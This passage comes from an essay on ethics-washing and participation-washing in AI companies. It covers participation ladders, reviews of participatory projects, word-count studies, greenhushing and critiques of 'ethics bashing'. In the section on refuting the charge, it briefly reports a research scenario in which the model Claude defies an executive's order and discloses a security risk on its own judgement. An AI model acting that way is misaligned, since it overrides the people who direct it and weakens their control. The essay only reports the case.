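| L1 | The public informs the company, which chooses when to ask and what to ask about | Participants make recommendations, and the company interprets them |
| L2 | The public's decision takes effect by default, and the company can change or veto it only by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance | Participants write rules that apply unless the company uses that procedure |
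| L3 | The public's decision is binding if it is feasible and within the agreed subject | Participants write rules that the company cannot veto |
| L4 | The company also commits in advance to hold a binding process whenever a certain condition is met | A new process begins automatically, for example before the company deploys a new model |
| L5 | A system of checks and balances takes over the whole subject, including how and when to consult | Democratic bodies also decide what should trigger a revision of the rules |

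Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's public constitution and Meta's Community Forums at L1. Two of them worked at Meta, but they did not rate it favorably. OpenAI's 2025 consultation would also be at L1 by their definitions, because the company chose the prompts, turned the answers into proposals and made the final decision.

Anthropic could have reached L2 with the same participants and website, but it would have had to fix in advance how it would combine, reword, and accept or reject their statements. The step from L1 to L2 is useful to outsiders because they can look for such a procedure in the company's announcement without knowing its motives. Arnstein's ladder also ranks processes by who holds power, but it gives less weight to what the organisers commit to beforehand.

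A process can reach a high level without being democratic. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders that reviews the company's decisions about individual posts, is at L4 for its rulings on those posts because it makes them regularly and they are binding. Its broader policy advice is only at L1. But the board was not designed to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore add 13 measures of quality, including whether participants are representative and well informed.

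Two of these measures are a company's commitment to a result and its ability to bind itself to that result. They differ because a chief executive may sincerely promise to follow the public's decision, but a successor could cancel the promise if it has no legal force. Another measure, legibility, is whether people who did not take part can understand and verify how the decision came about.

Ovadya and colleagues say their framework can show when organisations claim to be more democratic than they are. For example, a company at L1 can truthfully say that the public advised it, but not that the public made the decision.

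The scale is easier to abuse when a company can choose which area of decisions to apply it to, since each level covers only one. A company could give the public binding control over its chatbot's tone of voice and advertise an L3 process, while deciding alone which models to release. A critic who cites a level should also name the area it covers. The exception for decisions that aren't feasible also needs scrutiny, because a company that judges feasibility by itself effectively keeps a veto.

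### Can participants refuse the system?

In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) would not trust a company just because it consulted people generously. They compare AI developers to a benevolent dictator, whose subjects live well but have no guarantee that the good treatment will last. A developer who can exclude participants at any time, or choose which of their suggestions count, has the same kind of arbitrary power over them. They admit that the comparison is extreme, but it explains why they want participation to have "teeth".

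They mean legal duties. The law would require developers to work with an independent person or body trained in including the people a system affects, who would suggest whom to invite and check that the developers considered what those people said. Developers would have to disclose the suggestions they received and show how they had used them, and participants could contest the result. The EU's AI Act leaves companies more discretion. The recitals that Maas and Moreno Inglés quote mention involving outsiders only "when relevant" or "where appropriate".

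Maas and Moreno Inglés also think that real control requires the option of refusing a system altogether. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in its list of stages at which a group could make decisions about an AI system. The first stage is deciding whether anyone should build the system for the proposed use, and later stages cover the training data, the labels, and the model's design and objectives.

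An outsider can often learn from the invitation whether participants could reject the project. If a hospital asks patients how a diagnostic program should explain its results, it has probably already decided to use the program. If it later announces that patients approved the program, that is participation-washing, because they had no chance to reject it.

The demand for enforcement power is too strict as a test of honesty, because every voluntary consultation fails it, even one in which the company openly describes the consultation's limits and then adopts every suggestion. It is a better test of whether people can rely on having influence next time.

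Writers also disagree about whether so much participation is worthwhile. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that it is expensive and slow, may produce worse decisions, and needs a justification that AI does not usually provide, such as the creation of new coercive power over people. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer opt out of AI in medicine, finance and the courts. Their reply is good for those uses but weaker for a chatbot that people can choose not to use.

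### What could participants decide in practice?

By these standards, most early projects gave participants little power. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods.

| What participants did | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Helped to design the user interface | 80 |
| Worked with the same team more than once | 18 |
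| Helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Had a say in the model, such as its type, its objective or the threshold for its decisions | 8 |
| Stayed involved throughout the project | 3 |
| Could rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

In 74 of the projects, the leaders chose the participants themselves. Sixty-eight projects collected preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of those did so only once.

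The zero partly reflects how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers. They included only projects that described the design of an AI system, so a community that had turned AI down would probably not have produced a paper. The figures for the interface and the model are better evidence, because the selection did not exclude projects where participants worked on the model. These figures still cover only what researchers reported in published papers, which may leave out some of what happened.

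Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had worked on these projects. Many wanted to give participants more influence but lacked time, money or permission. One admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and thought this was still better than nothing. Another had asked participants to train models to make decisions in their place, because people could not vote a hundred times a day on where to send each delivery of resources. The interviews give no sign of cynicism, but there is a risk that somebody later exaggerates the participants' influence by advertising the two hours as community control.

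Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They found that commercial priorities were the main reason companies involved outsiders, so a commercial motive does little to show whether a consultation is washing or a serious effort.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) is newer and broader than the earlier review, and catalogues 131 projects from around the world. People took part in defining the problem in 85 of them and in governance in 72, but in training the model in only 16 and in developing it in nine. These numbers can't be used to judge whether practice has improved since the earlier review, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions and rejected those that offered only press releases.

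That rule for admission is useful in itself. Mushkani wants every record to state at which stage people took part, who they were, which decisions they influenced, and how their suggestions became decisions. A record without this information is "documentation-insufficient", a label that fits many corporate announcements. Using the label doesn't imply that a company lied, and the company can respond by publishing the missing facts.

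### What can word counts show?

Wilfley and colleagues examined OpenAI's language instead of its procedures. They found some form of the word "ethics" in only 3.8% of the web articles they searched, but in 31 of 180 research publications (17.2%). They conclude that OpenAI talks about ethics more to academics than to the public. Two of the three publications that used the word most had co-authors from outside the company, which fits that conclusion. But research papers are usually much longer than web articles, so they are more likely to contain any given word.

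The contrast within the web articles is larger. In 2024 "safe" and related words appeared 687 times, while the count for "ethics" was seven. The seven may be a number of articles, though, and the 687 a number of mentions. The yearly counts for "ethics" add up to 16, which is the number of articles containing the word, even though five of those articles used it more than once. The difference would still be very large if Wilfley and colleagues had counted both in the same way.

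Wilfley and colleagues also read the texts and found that some word counts were misleading. "Policy" appeared 143 times in the 2017 web articles, mostly in discussions of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a "policy" is the rule a program follows to choose its next action. The count alone could be mistaken for a surge of interest in government. The article with the most uses of "ethics" announced the appointment of a compliance officer, and the word appeared only in his previous job title at Uber.

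Even a perfect word count could not show why OpenAI chose its words. The company might avoid "ethics" to keep questions of justice out of the discussion, because "safety" describes its work more precisely, or because its editors prefer the word, and the count would be the same in each case. A count also cannot show whether the wording affects products, since engineers who test a model for racial bias may file the work under "safety".

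Wilfley and colleagues nevertheless conclude that they found significant ethics-washing. This goes further than their evidence, because a company that hardly ever uses the word "ethics" is an odd example of one that displays its ethics. To show washing, a critic would have to compare the company's claims about safety with its decisions about safety. Wilfley and colleagues recommend that future research compare statements with practice.

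Companies can also adapt to any test based on language. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) describes software meant to detect companies that exaggerate their use of AI. The software gives more weight to evidence of a company's operations than to its wording, partly because companies can easily change their wording once they know how the test works. The paper also calls for experts to review every result, since an honest young company could lose its funding over a false accusation. Expert review makes sense for charges of ethics-washing too, where the evidence is harder to find.

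### Evidence that separates the charges

Cynicism, overstatement and extraction leave different traces, and outsiders can obtain some of them much more easily than others.

| Evidence | What it helps to settle | Can outsiders get it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments made before the results are known | Overstatement | Yes, if the company made them in public |
| A record linking each proposal to a decision | Overstatement | Sometimes in part, rarely in full |
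| Decisions that cost the company something | Cynicism, by counting against it | Only when the decision becomes public |
| Internal messages, minutes and drafts | Cynicism | Rarely, and mostly through leaks, lawsuits or official inquiries |
| The terms that participants accepted | Extraction | Often, from the invitation or the participants |

A commitment is most informative when it specifies what the company will do with results it dislikes. For example, a company could promise to adopt any proposal that 70% of participants support unless an outside lawyer finds it illegal, and to publish the lawyer's reasons. If the company then rejects a proposal that meets those conditions, anyone can see that it broke its word. Outsiders can't check a vague promise to "take the results seriously" in this way.

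A record of decisions should let a reader follow a suggestion from the person who made it to the change it caused. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a public ledger designed to do this. Suppose residents notice that an image generator used for planning streets keeps leaving out continuous wheelchair paths. The ledger would record their complaint, the correction, and a test that staff could repeat on every later version. If a new version failed the test, an authorised community representative could ask the organisation to pause that use of the system.

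No organisation had used the full ledger when Mushkani described it, and current records contain much less than it requires. Mushkani examined documents from four urban projects with fairly deep public involvement. Three only partly described the links between contributions and changes, and the fourth did not describe them at all. Only one specified what it paid participants. Even projects that take participation seriously can therefore leave outsiders without the facts they need to judge a charge of extraction.

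Governments don't necessarily do better. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares how Australia, Colombia and the United States consulted the public about AI policy. Australia published a response that summarised people's views and explained what the government planned to do. Colombia said public feedback had improved its final draft, but neither it nor the United States published documents showing how officials had responded. Colombia's claim may well be true, but an outsider can't check it.

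Good records can also become a substitute for change. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines official documents on a tool for screening reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, a police camera network in Detroit, and the public oversight of surveillance technology in Oakland. It argues that agencies turn what residents tell them into meeting counts, coded feedback and compliance reports, which they can process without changing anything important. Of the three projects, only Oakland's partly avoided this. Mushkani sees a similar risk that organisations will fill in the ledger's fields instead of sharing power.

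This objection is strong against judging participation by the amount of paperwork, but weaker against a record that includes rejected proposals, because a long list of refusals on the subjects that mattered most to residents would expose the problem. A resident who objected to the cameras themselves should be able to find that objection in the record, in words they recognise, with the agency's answer beside it.

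A ledger also depends on honest entries, since it records what the developers say prompted each change. The invented company that credited the public with additions it had already written could link each one to a participant's proposal. To prevent this, a company could publish its draft before the consultation opens, or deposit it with an outsider if the text must stay secret. Anyone could then see which changes came afterwards.

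The best public evidence that a company is sincere about ethics is a decision that hurts its business, but outsiders seldom hear of such decisions. They learned of Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use because the dispute with the Defense Department became public. Most companies don't announce the products they abandon, and one that does may give an ethical reason for a decision it made to save money. A lack of such decisions is also hard to interpret, because a board may never have faced a serious conflict.

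Companies could make such decisions easier to observe by agreeing to them in advance. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues for audit rights and "pause triggers", conditions that require an organisation to suspend a system. If a company publishes a trigger, such as a set number of confirmed wrongful loan refusals, and gives an auditor access to the complaints, outsiders can learn whether it kept its promise when doing so was expensive.

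Internal documents come closest to proving cynicism, but outsiders have the least control over whether they see them. A court or legislature can order a company to hand them over, while a journalist or researcher usually has to wait for a leak. Ochigame could quote messages about the Partnership on AI because he worked in the group that received them. Many employees can't speak so freely. Biddle and colleagues cite a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. An outsider who can't see the minutes of an ethics board can still ask whether its former members are free to describe them.

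## Do the charges do harm of their own?

Several scholars who object to charges of ethics-washing accept that companies do it. They worry about the side effects of the charges, such as damage to moral philosophy's reputation and the comfort accusers take in having someone else to blame.

### Ethics-bashing

By the end of 2019 the word "ethics" was "under siege" in technology policy, according to the legal scholar Bietti. Companies were using it to argue against regulation, and some of their critics had begun to treat ethics itself as a public-relations trick. She called the critics' mistake "ethics bashing". In a longer version of her paper, in the collection *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), she cites the human rights expert Philip Alston, who joked at a 2018 conference that he wanted to "strangle ethics".

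Bietti finds three fallacies in this kind of criticism:

- Critics set ethics against law. Paul Nemitz had asked which problems of AI society could leave to ethics and which needed enforceable rules from a democratic process. Bietti replies that people write and interpret laws in the light of their moral views, so lawmaking already involves ethics.
- Critics confuse ethics with the self-interested politics of company ethics boards.
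- Critics set ethics against social justice, as though ethics dealt only with individual choices and technical repairs.

She replies to all three that anyone who says a company did wrong is making a moral claim and needs moral reasons to support it. A critic who rejects moral reasoning along with the ethics boards cannot explain what is wrong with the boards.

She uses the example of surveillance to show what philosophy can still do. Many people find surveillance creepy, but a legislator can't work out from that feeling what law to write. Philosophers can separate the reasons for objecting, which may support different laws. Surveillance may make people censor themselves, it may lead to harm such as discrimination, or it may be disrespectful in itself because it is covert and falls on some people more than others. Someone who cares mainly about harm could accept surveillance with strong protections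 against discrimination, while someone who finds it disrespectful might want a ban.

None of this is a defence of ethics boards. Bietti argues that in-house ethics does society little good because the company pays for it and sets its limits. She says IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020 because of political pressure after George Floyd's death, not because of its internal ethics process. In-house ethics also loses much of its value as inquiry if a philosopher may ask how to make an algorithm more accurate but not whether the police should use it. Even good work can mislead the public into thinking that someone has dealt with the problem. Bietti thinks Facebook's Oversight Board, for example, draws attention to decisions about individual posts and away from the algorithms that choose what users see.

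One of her examples is more favourable to ethics boards than her argument is. She writes that a company's board can hardly start a push for strict limits on a technology. Yet she mentions that the board at Axon, which makes equipment for the police, recognised the need for public oversight of facial recognition.

It is also unclear how many critics are guilty of ethics-bashing. Nemitz may not be, since a person can accept that every law expresses moral views and still prefer a rule that courts enforce to a principle a company applies to itself. Green, who edited the collection, writes that hardly anyone doubts ethics is desirable, and that the main dispute is over what it involves and who gets to define it. Bietti's warning fits careless uses of "ethics-washing" better than the writers who made the term known.

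The critics may not have given ethics its bad name. Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, observe that ethical standards in any official report now arouse "instant suspicion". They blame this largely on a confusion between ethics and politics, in which companies set up ethics boards for the political purpose of avoiding regulation. Wagner, whose 2018 chapter popularised "ethics-washing", and Delacroix warn against treating ethics and regulation as rivals. They want ethics to be the law's "critical best friend". Their model is British health care, where professional ethics and legal rules have long influenced each other, and they think people who work with data need professional institutions too.

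### Would "politics" be harder to wash?

In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, Gijs van Maanen accepts Bietti's distinction between ethics and what companies do with it. But he argues that if companies can misuse ethics so easily, the fault may lie partly in how philosophers practise it.

He blames their fondness for principles, which a company can publish without changing anything. He cites a controlled study in which ethical guidelines had no effect on the behaviour of software engineers. He also describes the experience of Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who served on an American commission on the ethics of medical research in the 1970s. Its members held very different beliefs but could usually agree on what to do in a particular case. They began to disagree when they discussed the principles behind their decisions.

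Van Maanen would therefore replace lists of principles with questions, three of which he adapts from the political philosopher Raymond Geuss. Who does what to whom, and for whose benefit? When is the right moment to act? What makes the present arrangement seem legitimate? He adds a fourth, about whom to involve in answering them. He would also replace the label "ethics" with "politics", and suggests that ethicists order new business cards to match, because he thinks companies would find that word harder to use in their publicity.

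The questions are an improvement, because a company can't answer "for whose benefit?" with a statement of its values. The new label seems less promising, because "democratic" is a political word and OpenAI was already using it in 2023 for a consultation whose results it could ignore.

Judging case by case also has a weakness, as the history van Maanen recounts shows. In the 17th century, Blaise Pascal attacked the casuists, religious thinkers who reasoned from cases, because he thought they lost sight of their faith in the details. A company with a product to launch has a strong incentive to decide that its own case is exceptional.

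### When the accused are academics

In 2026 van Maanen, Herzog and colleagues wrote about ethics-washing in universities on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. Their post begins with two cases based on real ones. "Sarah", an assistant professor of law, refuses to be the ethics adviser to a project on digital surveillance because she thinks its aims conflict with human rights. Months later she finds that the project listed her as its adviser during the application process and won its grant. She complains to the funder and gets no reply. "Adam", a doctoral student, joins a project with a technology firm and government officials after hearing that the team will put his ethical recommendations into practice. His colleagues argue with the recommendations or ignore them.

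Neither Sarah nor Adam has done anything dishonest, but a public charge against either project could damage them as well as the people responsible. Herzog and colleagues therefore object to making individual researchers solely responsible for avoiding ethics-washing. A company might fund a professorship because it expects a scandal, and applicants would have no way of knowing. Universities may gain even more from such deals than researchers do, which could explain why they have been slow to respond.

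The post also distinguishes ethics-washing from the steering of research, which Thomas Metzinger and Rodrigo Ochigame complained about. A sponsor steers research when scholars adopt its questions instead of their own. In ethics-washing, the sponsor uses the collaboration to draw attention away from a problem. The distinction is fair to researchers because their work may be sound whatever the sponsor wanted from it.

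Scholars who take such posts sometimes say that somebody worse would do the job if they refused. Herzog and colleagues answer that this argument could justify almost anything. They want academics to agree on a line as a profession, so that anyone who refuses knows that others will refuse too. They admit that academics find it hard to police one another, and they leave where to draw the line for later discussion. Even if all academics respected the line, a company could still hire a consultant.

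One reader, Paula Boddington, replied that she had taken a job on the ethics of an EU-funded genomics project and found almost nothing to do. The research was already under way, and she spent three years making up tasks. She also said that social scientists routinely have to consult affected groups, and that at worst this is superficial and "followed by the pretence that it made a difference". Another reader's mother had advised on energy projects in international development, and companies ignored her reports. These anecdotes suggest that the problem is older than AI, but people with bad experiences are the most likely to comment on such a post.

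### Can anyone refute the charge?

Companies complain, with some justification, that critics fault them whatever they do. Critics call a company negligent if it does nothing about ethics, and call its ethics board a front if it sets one up.

Some critics do leave companies no way to show that their interest in ethics is genuine. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), a blog post that quotes the Daily Nous discussion, calls it "naïve, and in fact ridiculous" to assume that technology capitalists have such an interest. It says companies typically hire ethicists to approve their projects and fire those who object. The post also describes a research scenario in which Anthropic's model Claude defied an executive's order and disclosed a security risk. The researchers said a model should not be able to override human decisions, and the post treats this as evidence that such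 models exist to enrich their owners. If the researchers had praised Claude's disobedience instead, the same critic could have called that advertising.

People easily slip into this way of thinking. In a television documentary, Boddington saw her book on AI ethics on a coffee table at Anthropic's offices and concluded that it was there for show. She may be right, but she probably would not have thought better of the company if the book had not been there.

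A charge of overstatement avoids the problem, because a company can do something about ethics and describe it accurately. If it says that its panel only gives advice, it has answered the charge, though critics may still think the panel too weak. The definition used by Wilfley and colleagues also avoids the problem, because it depends on whether ethics works as a binding constraint. A documented case of a board stopping a profitable product would count against the charge. Even a charge of cynicism avoids the problem if the critic says in advance what would disprove it. But if the charge rules out good faith from the start, nothing can disprove it, so it gives no information about any particular company.

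Bietti's third argument is a harder case. If sincere and useful ethics work can still lull the public, a company's good work counts against it as much as its bad work does. But researchers could look for this effect, for instance by testing whether people who read about a new ethics board become less keen on regulation. Bietti also accepts that some companies may be exceptions.

Companies have similar difficulty defending themselves. Van Maanen notes that Paul de Laat tried to answer the charge in 2021 using material companies published about themselves. De Laat acknowledged that such material can't show much about whether they follow their own principles. When neither side can prove its case, a critic can say a company's claims are unproven, which is a weaker accusation than calling its ethics board a front but easier to defend.

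Some of these disputes are partly about what "ethics" means. Data & Society's *Too Big a Word* distinguishes ethics as a company's internal procedures from ethics as a judgement on its business, as Jake Metcalf did in his comments on Google's council. When a critic wants to know whether a company should be selling a product at all and a manager responds with a list of new review procedures, the critic may think the manager is dodging the question, while the manager may decide that nothing will ever satisfy such critics.

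### Does the charge keep companies quiet?

Companies sometimes say nothing about their environmental efforts, even when the efforts are real, a practice called greenhushing. Monash Lens' *Greenhushing* (2024) reports that many Australian firms with carbon-neutral certificates don't advertise them. If charges of ethics-washing also lead companies to stay silent, outsiders could lose the records they need to judge those companies.

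*An investigation of how and why organizations enact greenhushing* (2025) compared the online content of 300 hotels with their sustainability ratings and found that greenhushing was widespread. The researchers also interviewed 16 people who worked in marketing for service businesses, who said they feared being accused of greenwashing and lacked confidence in their own practices. In the University of Bath's *‘Greenhushing’ is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying their environmental wins* (2025), the researchers suggest that businesses with real achievements could protect themselves by publishing evidence, such as photographs from before and after installing more efficient lighting.

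However, greenhushing was especially common among the less sustainable hotels. This weakens the objection, because the threat of criticism may mostly discourage hotels that have little to boast about. The interviews also can't establish that fear caused the silence, since a marketer would probably rather blame unfair criticism than admit the hotel hadn't done much.

Other pressures keep companies quiet too. Monash Lens mentions the risk that public companies could be sued in the United States. CleanTechnica (2025) describes political pressure on North American financial firms, some of which had joined an alliance that promised net-zero portfolios by 2050. Conservative critics called the alliance anti-competitive collusion, and the Trump administration made it riskier to support climate goals. CleanTechnica also lists fear of greenwashing accusations as a cause, which it calls "hypocrisy avoidance".

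The evidence that the charges silence AI companies is indirect. People in the industry told Groves and colleagues that publishing the results of public participation might bring bad publicity, which gives companies a reason to stay silent but doesn't show how often they do. Wilfley and colleagues found that OpenAI rarely uses the word "ethics" on its website, and took this for ethics-washing. It could be closer to greenhushing, since a company may avoid the word if it arouses suspicion, but we can't tell from their count which it is. OpenAI did publish a detailed account of its 2025 consultation, five years after Sloane and colleagues warned of participation-washing, so the charge has not silenced everyone. To repeat the hotel study for AI, researchers would need independent ratings of companies' ethics work to compare with what the companies say about it.

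If the charge does deter disclosure, a milder form that alleges a mistake rather than a lie should deter less. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of research on software that looks for misleading climate claims, notes that many such claims come from error or miscommunication by companies that are genuinely trying. A company can correct a mistake without much embarrassment, but if critics call the mistake a lie, its lawyers will probably advise it to publish less next time.

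### Does it matter why a company did it?

Bietti would ask whether in-house philosophers are free to question what their employer wants. She advises critics not to dwell on the philosophers' intentions, since people with good intentions can still do harm.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, also set motive aside. They reviewed projects that use large language models to help people deliberate and make collective decisions. Large technology companies had funded many of these projects. They acknowledged that some people might dismiss such projects as "democracy-washing", but judged them on their merits.

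The projects used language models for four tasks: summarising what people say, finding or writing statements that many people would support, predicting how individuals would vote, and leading discussions. Some results look impressive. In one project, GPT-4 generated new statements from participants' opinions, and 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally".

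Lazar and Manuali still reached a mixed verdict. They think some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves, apart from the decisions they produce, and that machines should not take over those parts. Even if a model predicted a citizen's vote perfectly, the citizen would not have taken part. They would keep language models well away from formal decisions, but they think the models could help people find information, organise and hold their leaders to account.

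This is more useful than an accusation of democracy-washing would have been, because it applies equally to a project with no corporate money and shows the researchers what to change. An essay that Manuali co-wrote for New Global Politics takes the same approach to the phrase "democratizing AI", which technology companies often use to mean giving more people access to AI. Its objection is that democracy also requires a fair, free and equal way of making collective decisions, which holds even if the companies mean well.

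A company's motive matters more when it makes a promise than when it offers a method. A method for summarising opinions works equally well whoever paid for it, but the value of a promise to keep consulting the public depends on what the company will do when it dislikes the answers. Unless the promise is binding, the company's reasons for making it are evidence of whether it will keep it.

### Is more participation the right remedy?

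Critics who allege participation-washing often want participants to have more power. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, thinks this is the wrong remedy, and gives five reasons:

- The call for broad participation rests on weak grounds, because it doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy.
- Participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions.
- It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
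- It is morally short-sighted, so the public would overlook some problems and create others.
- It is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that make people ask for it.

He would prefer to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. If a bank's algorithm unfairly refuses loans to people in a poor neighbourhood, for instance, they might gain more from an accountable regulator that can punish the bank than from evening workshops about the algorithm.

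Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer opt out of AI in areas such as medicine and the courts. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible at first glance but mistaken. They accept that democratizing AI may have drawbacks and argue only against dismissing it too early.

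Even if Himmelreich is right, a charge of participation-washing can still be true. A company that falsely says the public wrote its rules has misled people, whether or not the public ought to write them. But the remedy would then be for the company to describe the public's role accurately, and critics would need a separate argument for giving participants more power.

### Us-washing

Harcourt, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, has no sympathy for ethics-washing, which he compares to "a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor". But he thinks its critics can fall into "us-washing", a term he believes he invented, by treating AI as bad and themselves as good when AI's faults are largely human. He likens this to scapegoating, in which a community symbolically loads its sins onto an animal and then feels pure.

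Harcourt's example is a notice he once saw taped to the back of a cash register at a railway station: "smile when you give change". A smile given on orders is worth little, he writes, because it turns a human being into an instrument of customer satisfaction. It is no surprise that humans, having invented this practice, went on to build chatbots that "commiserate" with the bereaved. Harcourt doesn't excuse the customers. They got used to smiling cashiers and wrote lonely-hearts advertisements that listed their requirements for a partner. Now some of them talk for hours to a machine whose "patience" is worth far less than a person's.

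"Us" is too broad because it includes both the cashier and whoever wrote the notice. People who enjoy using a chatbot are partly responsible for the demand for it, but not for a misleading announcement about the company's ethics board.

Harcourt's argument is stronger against the hope that participation will make AI better. People bring their own desires to a consultation. If users like a chatbot that flatters them, a company that faithfully follows their wishes may build one, and nobody could fairly accuse it of participation-washing.
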